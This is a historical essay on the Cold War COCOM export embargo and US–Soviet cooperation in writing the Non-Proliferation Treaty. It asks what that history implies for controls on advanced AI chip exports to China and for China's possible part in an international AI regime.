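# The COCOM embargo and US–Soviet nuclear nonproliferation cooperation, and what they imply for AI chip controls on China

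## An embargoed state that helped to run the nuclear regime

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods and technology to the Soviet Union and other communist states. They coordinated the restrictions through an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). In the same decades the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two countries drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. They also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports.

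The suppliers' group began with confidential talks in London on 23 April 1975. David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff listed the seven participants in a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the first meeting to November 1975, the month the suppliers settled their guidelines.) Six of the seven had belonged to COCOM for more than twenty years. The Soviet Union, COCOM's main target, was therefore a founding member of another Western-led suppliers' group.

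The same officials in Washington handled both the embargo and nonproliferation cooperation with the Soviet Union. In September 1975 Elliott and Lodal sent Kissinger a single memorandum that covered what to seek at the next London meeting, which Soviet diplomats would attend, and what to tell France. France wanted the United States to relax its position in COCOM on reactor exports, and hoped to sell the Soviet Union six to twelve power reactors.

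### Why the West withheld technology

The Cold War was the rivalry between two armed blocs that formed after the Second World War. The United States, Canada and their West European allies founded NATO in 1949. The Soviet Union and seven East European states signed the Warsaw Pact in May 1955.

Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace the reasoning behind the embargo to NATO's military strategy. NATO governments concluded that they could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons, and that for political and economic reasons they should not try. They chose to offset the Pact's larger numbers with better weapons. This strategy could work only while NATO held a technological lead, so it committed the alliance to keep developing new technology and prevent the Soviets from getting it.

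The allies mostly agreed on keeping weapons out of Soviet hands, but they argued over dual-use technology, meaning civilian goods that also have military value. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter on COCOM from the study *Technology and East-West Trade*, gives jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples. A computer that schedules trains can also help to design a missile, and the seller cannot reliably know how the buyer will use it. Computers and related technology were among the most frequent entries on COCOM's embargo list, and American firms were the preferred or only source of many of them.

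Governments enforce such lists through export licences. A licence is official permission to ship a specified item abroad, usually to a named buyer for a stated use. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide which goods needed a licence and punish violators, with almost no public comment or judicial review. COCOM issued no licences and had no power to punish violators. Its members applied the common list through their own licensing offices, and one-time exceptions required their unanimous approval.

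COCOM also targeted China. During the Korean War its members set up a separate committee for trade with China and North Korea, and for several years its rules were harsher than those for the Soviet Union. The members dropped the difference in 1957. In 1985, at American initiative, they made the rules for China looser than those for other communist states.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

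Nuclear power is a dual-use technology. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be separated from the spent fuel and made into a bomb. The State Department's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a history of the negotiations, records that forecasters expected the world to be producing enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day by 1985.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

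The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). Safeguards are inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how much nuclear material a country has and where it goes, so that a government that diverts some of it to weapons runs a real risk of discovery. In return, these states get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes (Article IV) and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

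The nuclear-weapon states gave up much less. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them (Article I). They may keep their weapons while they negotiate, and they need not accept safeguards. The Soviet Union made full use of that exemption. In 1974 West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, asked whether the Soviet leaders would accept IAEA inspection of a reactor that a German firm hoped to sell them, and they refused. The State Department's *Options Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group* summarises the usual Soviet view that safeguards are pointless for an advanced weapons power.

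The treaty also controls exports. Article III forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Exporters turned that duty into a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers the requirement for inspection. The rule did not cover know-how, and France, a large exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. The London talks of 1975 were an attempt to close both gaps.

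The Soviet Union was therefore subject to two systems of export control at once. COCOM's members treated it as an adversary because they classified buyers by their side in the Cold War. Under the nuclear suppliers' rules, which depended on whether a buyer already had the bomb, it was an insider. It had further standing as one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Nonproliferation Treaty and received new members' ratifications.

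The two systems were in some tension even on paper. Article IV promises all parties the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear uses, but COCOM kept a separate list of nuclear items that its members would not freely sell to the Soviet Union, which was a party. In practice, Washington and Moscow mostly limited their own exports to third states in parallel, and their cooperation did not require either to give the other controlled technology.

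### The two policies side by side

The table sets the main dates of the embargo beside those of the nuclear regime. The history of the suppliers' group comes from the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), and the account of COCOM's later changes comes from the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The 1987 entry concerns Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which had illegally supplied the Soviet Union with high-precision milling machines. Multinational Monitor (1987) described the disclosure of these sales as one of the two events that most shaped American export policy that year.

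| Embargo | Nuclear nonproliferation |
|---|---|
| November 1949: Western governments agree on COCOM's framework | 1949: first Soviet nuclear test |
| 1 January 1950: COCOM begins work | August 1957: Western powers propose limits on nuclear transfers |
| 1951: Battle Act threatens to cut US aid to allies that break the embargo | 1961: UN General Assembly calls for a nonproliferation agreement |
| 1957: COCOM ends its stricter rules for China | 24 August 1967: identical US and Soviet draft treaties |
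| 1969: new US export law gives more weight to trade | 1 July 1968: NPT opens for signature; 5 March 1970: in force |
| 1974: US Congress ties Soviet trade status to emigration | May 1974: Indian nuclear explosion |
| 1975: Washington agrees to a COCOM exception for a German reactor sale to Moscow, on conditions | 23 April 1975: nuclear suppliers meet in London |
| 1979–80: invasion of Afghanistan; COCOM ends exceptions for Moscow | 1978: suppliers' guidelines become public; meetings lapse |
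| 1985: COCOM eases its rules for China | 10 June 1985: Soviet safeguards agreement takes effect |
| 1987: Toshiba–Kongsberg sales come to light | September 1988: IAEA board approves Chinese safeguards agreement |
| June 1990: COCOM agrees to overhaul its industrial list | Early 1990s: suppliers' group resumes meetings |
| 31 March 1994: COCOM ceases to exist | 1994: NPT still in force |

Détente, the easing of East–West tension, easily explains the table's entries for the first half of the 1970s. It favoured both more trade and more arms control, so one would expect the embargo to soften as nuclear cooperation grew. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, COCOM's members agreed to propose no embargo exceptions for Moscow as long as the occupation lasted. Yet in June 1982, with that policy in force, the Soviet government announced that it was ready to put some of its nuclear installations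 under IAEA safeguards, which it had refused to do for years. The suppliers' group had stopped meeting in 1978, before the invasion, and its main quarrel was among Western members, with France and West Germany opposing a rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

After the Cold War, COCOM's members cut their list of controlled civilian technologies by a third and then, as Tech Monitor reported, by half. They eventually decided that a body for East–West controls no longer had a purpose, and ended the embargo. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the broader export-control group that replaced COCOM, welcomed Russia as a participant in September 1995. The NPT outlasted the embargo, and in May 1995 its members decided to keep it in force indefinitely.

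### The question for AI

AI chips now occupy something like the place that computers had on COCOM's list. They are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, or more, until the model does well on its training data. This takes so much arithmetic that developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, link many thousands of chips in data centres.

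More computing power lets a developer train larger models on more data and try more ideas. It also matters after training, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer on a problem. Better algorithms and data can get more out of the same hardware, but chips are much easier to control than algorithms because they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States and some of its allies restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

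The Soviet precedent bears on whether the United States could keep denying China those chips while China helped to sponsor and enforce an international AI regime. This agreement would limit who may develop or spread the most capable AI systems, and how. It would have to bind China's own developers and restrain countries other than the two leading powers.

Combining an embargo with cooperation would be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because chips are a main ingredient of the systems that an AI regime would govern. The embargo and the agreement would therefore apply to the same goods. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear regime with its own bombs and the means to make more, and American officials judged in 1975 that its stocks and production of fissionable material were more than adequate for its military and civil needs. An embargo on Western computers and machine tools could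 slow Soviet industry without threatening Moscow's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

Whether the Cold War offers an encouraging answer also depends on what one means by saying that the embargo and nuclear cooperation coexisted.

The weakest meaning is that both policies existed at the same time. The table establishes that, but their overlap proves little, because governments can pursue policies that undercut each other for years.

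A stronger meaning is that neither policy damaged the other. Showing this would require evidence that Moscow did not hold back nuclear cooperation in protest at COCOM, and that Washington did not weaken COCOM to keep its nuclear partners happy. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, describes US–Soviet nonproliferation work as "largely immune" to the political storms around it, but it is concerned with general relations and does not examine the embargo. The two policies certainly overlapped in the German reactor sale. The United States at first refused its consent in COCOM because the Soviet Union would not accept safeguards. In 1975, President Ford decided to allow the sale if Moscow supplied the uranium and gave an assurance of peaceful use, according to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 298*. Officials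 had warned that dropping the safeguards condition could do harm at the coming NPT review conference and could hurt the international reception of the common supplier rules that Washington was trying to establish.

The most demanding meaning is that the embargoed state became a full co-guarantor of the regime, one that helped to write the rules, kept them, and pressed other states to keep them. The Soviet record on this standard is strong but has gaps. Moscow co-wrote the treaty, and Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll could find no area in which Soviet export policy was less restrictive than American policy. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and urged it to act. Western pressure then halted the preparations, although South Africa went on to build six bombs. But Soviet reactors stayed outside IAEA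 inspection until 1985. Non-nuclear states also complained of "superpower collusion", which is some evidence that the partnership was effective and also a sign that it caused resentment.

The co-guarantor sense is the one that matters for China, because China has advanced AI developers of its own and can sell or give away what they make. If it only tolerated an AI regime that others ran, third states that disliked the rules could get AI from China instead. The nuclear suppliers faced this problem with France in 1974. A US interagency committee warned that exporters might abandon the trigger list if they seriously feared that France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. France had declared in 1968 that it would behave as though it had signed the NPT, but the other exporters were still not sure that it would.

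## How COCOM restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union

No treaty bound COCOM's members, so they also had to trust one another to keep their commitments. The framework they completed in November 1949 was most likely a gentlemen's agreement, and it was probably never written down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. COCOM began with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined early in 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953.

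Secrecy and informality helped hold COCOM together. West German officials told interviewers for the 1979 study that it would probably collapse if it were made formal, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly and France would not publicly admit to belonging. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out to protect their neutrality, although Swedish and Swiss firms could supply some of the technology on COCOM's list.

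American aid had brought the allies into COCOM. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act threatened to cut off aid to any ally that sold embargoed goods, but Washington never did so. The act let the president continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and a COCOM exception gave him grounds to do so. The members stayed after the aid dwindled, partly because they regarded the Soviet Union as a military threat and partly because membership was convenient. Japan, for example, could cite the embargo list as a reason to refuse if either of its communist neighbours pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of military value.

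### The three lists

COCOM kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members seldom disagreed that weapons and nuclear materials should be controlled, so most of their work concerned the industrial list. This list covered dual-use goods in ten groups, from metalworking machinery to rubber products, and had three levels of control, called International Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without an exception. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity. They could sell List III goods freely, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to COCOM.

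COCOM's embargo list defined items by technical specifications, so a firm could often sell the Soviet Union a slower computer or a simpler machine tool when the better model was embargoed. Members reviewed the specifications every three or four years. Governments submitted proposals at least four months ahead, others answered with counterproposals, and they then negotiated in two rounds. Technical groups in Washington prepared the American position on each item. They asked whether neutral or communist countries could already make it, what military use it had, and whether a buyer could reverse-engineer it.

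The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war the members cut it to 170 by August 1954 and, following a further review, to 118 in July 1958. It had 149 items in March 1976. COCOM never published its list, so these counts are estimates that two researchers, Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, assembled from national lists and interviews.

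The number of items on COCOM's list is only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was. By the 1970s, most changes made at a review updated technical descriptions. When a speed limit for computers stayed the same while ordinary computers got faster, the embargo became stricter every year without any items being added to the list.

Removing an item required unanimity, just as adding one did. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter from a 1987 study, describes this as a weakness because a single government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and they might then enforce it carelessly. The United States usually wanted the longest list, and it also controlled some goods alone. In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 38 such categories of industrial goods. GAO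 noted that American exporters lost those sales, while firms in other countries faced no similar restriction.

### How a computer sale went through the system

In the late 1970s the American manufacturer Sperry Univac wanted to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency, which planned to use it to route messages for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Officials looked hard at such systems because some were easy to modify for military command and control, according to a computer-industry source quoted in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*.

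An American exporter first needed approval from its own government. The Commerce Department handled licence applications and had to consult the Defense Department on security. Requests for a COCOM exception went to a working group under the State Department. The group also included the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, and the CIA advised it. If the group could not agree, more senior officials took up the case. They considered the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the Soviet Union could get something similar from a country outside COCOM.

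If Washington approved, its delegation put the request to the weekly meeting in Paris. The other members had 18 days to answer, with an automatic two-week extension and further extensions if the requesting government allowed them. Any one of them could block the sale. They could also attach conditions, such as requiring a weaker machine or limiting who used it.

A presidential directive for COCOM's 1974 computer review, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), set out the conditions the United States wanted on computer sales. COCOM would approve mid-range computers automatically after 28 days if the Soviet user signed a promise of peaceful use and gave the seller access to the site. The seller's staff would visit every month, or every quarter for weaker machines, to check that the computer had not been moved and was still being used for the approved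 work. For computers faster than 32 million bits per second, officials would examine each case and allow only demonstrably peaceful uses.

President Jimmy Carter denied the licence for the TASS sale in July 1978, while his administration was using export restrictions to protest at the trial of the Soviet dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. He reversed the decision in April 1979. According to the 1979 study, the contract eventually went to a French firm. Sperry Univac evidently still had some business with TASS, though, because JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported that Carter decided to cancel a computer sale to the agency after the invasion of Afghanistan.

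West German officials found the reversals bewildering. They wanted licences to depend on the technology, not on human rights in the Soviet Union at the time. Other Europeans suspected that Washington held up sales until foreign competitors gave up, then approved them for American firms. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none.

Most requests had an easier time, as the figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* show.

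| Year | Requests | American requests | Rejected | Value of approved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 (41%) | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 (44%) | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 (43%) | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 (39%) | 31 | $214 million |

In 1967 the approved exceptions had been worth only $11 million. Inflation accounts for some of the rise, but most of it came from détente and Soviet demand for computers. The United States argued for the strictest embargo, but it also requested the most exceptions, because American firms led the world in computers. It was also the main objector, opposing 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977.

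An approval rate above 95 per cent is a poor measure of how strict the embargo was, because governments had little reason to submit cases they expected to lose and sometimes made sales without asking for an exception. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind when it learned that France was already supplying similar ones. COCOM turned the request down. The French had never asked for an exception and would not admit to the sales, so the Americans could not use them as a precedent.

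### From products to know-how

In February 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel argued that export controls focused on the wrong things. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The panel's four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that a country gained most from learning how to design and manufacture a product, and much less from buying it.

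For example, a ministry that buys a computer gets one machine, but if the seller builds it a computer factory and trains its engineers, the ministry can make many more, improve the design and apply the same skills to other equipment. Once the seller has taught those skills, it cannot take them back. Promises to use know-how only for peaceful purposes are also worth little, and the panel said officials should not rely on them.

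The panel wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacture, especially when the seller also taught the buyer to use them;
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine or tester without which a production line could not work properly;
- products that came with extensive know-how about operating or maintaining them.

It also said the United States should judge a sale by what the buyer could already do. The United States should refuse a technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, but could allow one that took the buyer only a step further along its existing path. It recommended that COCOM drop finished products from its list unless they had direct military significance, and that the United States provide no more strategic know-how to any member that let revolutionary technology reach a communist country.

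Washington had already moved some way in this direction with the 1974 computer directive, which raised the speed limit for finished machines but kept the restrictions on the technology for making them. After the Bucy report, the Pentagon went much further and drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Wrubel says ran to 800 pages.

The Bucy panel had hoped for a shorter list of products and tighter control of know-how. In practice, control of know-how tightened but the list shrank little. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on COCOM and the current controls on China, argues that the emphasis on know-how widened American controls, since the same manufacturing skills serve civilian and military industry. The Bucy report even objected to the spread of ordinary commercial computers, arguing that they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

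The allies were slow to follow. Several said their laws let them control equipment but not know-how, and most European officials thought it impossible to separate a technology from the product. In 1985, COCOM's ministers were still only endorsing work on the problem.

### No exceptions for Moscow

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, COCOM's members agreed, at American urging, to stop granting exceptions for Moscow. The ban covered only goods under the general embargo. Governments could still license less sensitive items at their own discretion, so trade in technology shrank but did not stop.

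President Ronald Reagan then persuaded the COCOM allies to meet at ministerial level in January 1982, for the first time in 25 years. Further high-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985. The members added machine tools, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, robotics, telephone switching equipment and software to the list. They also settled a ten-year argument over computers by removing the weaker models. The most powerful computers, those above a set threshold, could be sold only if all 15 members agreed. Defense Department officials quoted in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* treated that threshold as an effective ban, while Commerce officials described it as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

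The National Academies panel judged in 1987 that COCOM had become "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". The panel thought the weakest point was the sale of controlled goods to other Western countries, where dealers could ship them on to the East. Few members checked such buyers, and only the United States required foreign firms to get permission before re-exporting its goods. The allies resented that rule as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

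### Theft, smuggling and the Toshiba case

The KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing this around the world, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The Farewell documents, which an engineer from the directorate passed to the West, show that the Soviet programme met more than 3,500 specific requests from industrial ministries for hardware and documents in 1976–80. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports that the Soviets estimated about 70 per cent of the items they acquired in the West were under export control.

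Much of the trade in embargoed goods was ordinary smuggling. American officials who reviewed 51 cases in the mid-1970s found that nearly 80 per cent involved illegal activity in Western Europe, often after the goods had left the United States with a valid licence. The cases mostly involved computers, semiconductors and the equipment for making them. Tips from other companies exposed more than half of the cases, which supports the claim of French and German officials that commercial rivals were useful in detecting violations.

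The best-known failure of national enforcement began in 1980, when a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections approached a small Japanese firm about machine tools. John Walker, an American spying for the Soviet Union, had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Moscow wanted better machines to cut smoother propellers, which would be quieter.

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviets four milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes them as two storeys high and able to cut propellers 30 feet across. The machines could control nine axes at once. COCOM's rules barred tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine falsely told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian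 state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and gave its own government a similarly false description. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, in 1983.

American intelligence detected the sale in 1986, and Japan twice rejected the accusation. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, dates the turning point to January 1987, when the United States presented its evidence at a COCOM meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation, and Japan admitted the violation later that year. National governments imposed the punishments. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and in August 1988 the US Congress passed sanctions against the firms.

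Nobody has established how much damage the sale did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Many who drew attention to the affair had other aims. The CIA officer recalls that Defense Department officials leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, and that members of Congress used it in the quarrel over Japan's trade surplus.

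The case is better evidence of how compliance among members weakened. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules.

### How much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union

Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson (1973), in *Study of the COCOM System*, told President Richard Nixon that every agency considered the embargo effective and a valuable support for deterrence. The agencies disagreed about its future. The Defense Department wanted a campaign to strengthen allied support, while State and Commerce wanted to limit the list of embargoed goods to what they could justify on strategic grounds.

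Estimates of the American lead do not show how large it would have been without an embargo. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, said in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated from the Farewell documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from the department pressing for stronger controls. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the National Academies panel, which included former defence and intelligence chiefs, also questioned Pentagon claims that export controls had saved billions in defence spending.

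The main rival explanation for the Soviet lag is the Soviet economy. Factory managers gained little by taking risks on new methods, and central planning made it hard to find new suppliers. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey of what happened after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Years later many stood idle, and 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe Soviet ministries bidding against each other for the same smuggled computers. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all seek the same IBM machine.

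Copying also kept Soviet industry behind, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to the next one. A Hoover Institution review of earlier research found no substantial evidence that American controls had a significant effect on Soviet technology, and attributed more influence to the planned economy.

Critics of COCOM often say both that the Soviets stole the technology they needed and that they could not use what they got. These claims are in tension. If stolen technology closed half the gap in microelectronics, then access mattered and a tighter embargo would have kept the gap wider. But if Soviet industry could not use the technology, the leaks did little harm. Both claims can be partly true, in part because the armed forces had priority for money, equipment and the best engineers, and used foreign technology much better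 than civilian industry did.

Some evidence from East Germany suggests that industrial espionage raised productivity even in a planned economy. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) summarises an econometric study of industrial espionage by the Stasi, the East German secret police, between 1972 and 1989. The study estimates that without this espionage, the productivity gap with West Germany would have been more than 13 per cent larger. The estimate covers industrial secrets of all kinds, so it does not measure how effective COCOM was.

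The Soviet Union had adapted to an earlier embargo. In November 1962 the United States tried through NATO to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the order. The Soviet Union bought pipe elsewhere, expanded its own production, and finished the pipeline about a year late.

The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that COCOM was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. That seems right, since Moscow lobbied hard against the controls and spent heavily on evading them. But it could still buy a good deal of Western technology legally and steal much of the rest. Soviet willingness to work with Washington on nuclear weapons is therefore better evidence of what a state would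 accept under a leaky embargo than under a tight one.

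## How Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but for several years they could not agree on its first article. Their disagreement was about how much access West Germany could have to American nuclear weapons as a member of NATO, and it had nothing to do with COCOM.

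### The plan for a NATO nuclear fleet

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many West Europeans doubted that the United States would defend them if Soviet missiles could hit American cities. Several governments considered building their own bombs. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter offered NATO a substitute, the multilateral nuclear force (MLF). The United States would give the alliance five submarines armed with Polaris missiles, and the American president would keep control of the missiles through coded switches. Under a later version, the vessels would have crews of mixed nationality.

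West Germany was the only strong supporter of the fleet among the allies, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a history from the Russian research institute PIR Center. Its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, considered nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty". Soviet officials objected that German sailors would get access to the missiles. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned at the end of 1964 that Moscow would regard the fleet as a hostile act.

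Washington also wanted to protect what it called the European option, according to ACDA (2025), the internal history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. This was the possibility that a united Western Europe would one day have its own nuclear force, outside American control. Soviet diplomats thought West Germany would dominate such a force.

The first American draft treaty, of 17 August 1965, would have allowed both plans. It banned transfers of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, and any step that increased the number of states or organisations with independent power to use them. The fleet was allowed because it could not fire without American consent. A European force was also allowed if it absorbed the British or French one, because the number of such states or organisations would not rise.

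Soviet negotiators said a whole fleet with hundreds of missiles could sail through the loophole. Their own draft of September 1965 prohibited giving groups of states any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Read literally, it would also have ended existing NATO arrangements. The United States had kept nuclear bombs in Western Europe since 1954, and under a "dual-key" system British crews could prepare a missile for launch but only Americans could arm its warhead. George Bunn, an American negotiator, told Soviet diplomats that these arrangements and NATO's nuclear consultations were "sacrosanct".

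By then the fleet had little support. France had threatened to leave NATO over it, and the alliance had stopped discussing it seriously by December 1964. William Foster, who directed the arms control agency, warned in 1965 that agreement on the fleet might take another two years and that Washington could end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty. The State Department was slow to give up the plan, partly out of concern for West Germany.

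By September 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had the outline of a deal. Both would accept a treaty that ruled out the fleet but left NATO's other arrangements alone, as long as the United States did not have to renounce the fleet openly and the Soviet Union did not have to endorse those arrangements.

### "To any recipient whatsoever"

Gromyko and Secretary of State Dean Rusk negotiated in New York that autumn, during the UN General Assembly. According to the American minutes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966), Rusk said on 22 September that the problem was not really between their two countries. He was worried about states that did not yet have the bomb, some of which he called "seven months pregnant". Gromyko agreed that time was short and noted that India had become more demanding within a year. He then asked whether there were still plans for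 a NATO fleet.

The Soviet account, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), includes two replies by Rusk missing from the American minutes. In the first, he said that he did not know either. In the second, which he asked to keep off the record, he said that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons.

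Two days later the ministers discussed three versions of Article I. The interpreter, William Krimer, recorded the differences in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*:

- One version banned transfers "through" military alliances. NATO could not pass a weapon on to West Germany, but it could still own one.
- The Soviet version banned transfers "to" military alliances, so NATO could not own one either.
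- The remaining version did not specify who might receive the weapons. It banned transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

Foster thought the last version solved the problem, because "any recipient" would include an alliance. He conceded that the Soviet wording was consistent with American law but said it would be politically unwise. According to the Soviet account, he added that it would rub salt in the allies' wounds. Gromyko objected that "any recipient" seemed to stop a country from transferring weapons to itself, and that each side would read the phrase its own way. He used three teacups to show what he meant by access through an alliance.

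At the end of September Foster tentatively accepted a ban on transfers made "individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance. Washington overruled him. The State Department thought a "public funeral" for the fleet was too large a concession, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. On 16 October Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended a new paragraph to Johnson in a telephone call, which the Miller Center's *A Paragraph on Nonproliferation* (1966) transcribes. McNamara admitted that the wording was not Gromyko's but saw a reasonable chance that Moscow would accept it with minor changes.

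The disagreement continued in November. Foster told the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, that the United States could hardly accept a clause about transfers on a group basis, according to *Concerning Roshchin's Conversation with Foster on November 17, 1966* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1966). The next day Foreign Minister Gromyko told the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow that the latest US wording was surprising, according to the minister's report to the Politburo, *Reception of US Charge d'Affaires in the USSR* (1966).

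In December the two sides tentatively settled on "to any recipient whatsoever". Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing the phrase after Foster threatened that Washington would not sign a treaty prohibiting nuclear sharing. If so, Gromyko proposed wording he had called unacceptable in September.

Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II bans non-nuclear states from receiving them. Neither article names the fleet, but together they rule it out because NATO would have been the recipient. They still allow the United States to keep its own weapons in West Germany under its own guard, because nobody else receives them.

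### What NATO kept

The allies had known about the talks but had not seen the wording, and the news of an agreement angered them. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, attacked Foster in public. After several months of discussions, Bonn accepted the first two articles on the basis of four American interpretations, written as questions and answers.

The United States told its allies that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Under this interpretation, NATO members could continue to consult and plan together. American weapons could stay on allied territory because no transfer took place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer apply. A future federal Europe could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members if it took over all its members' defence and external security.

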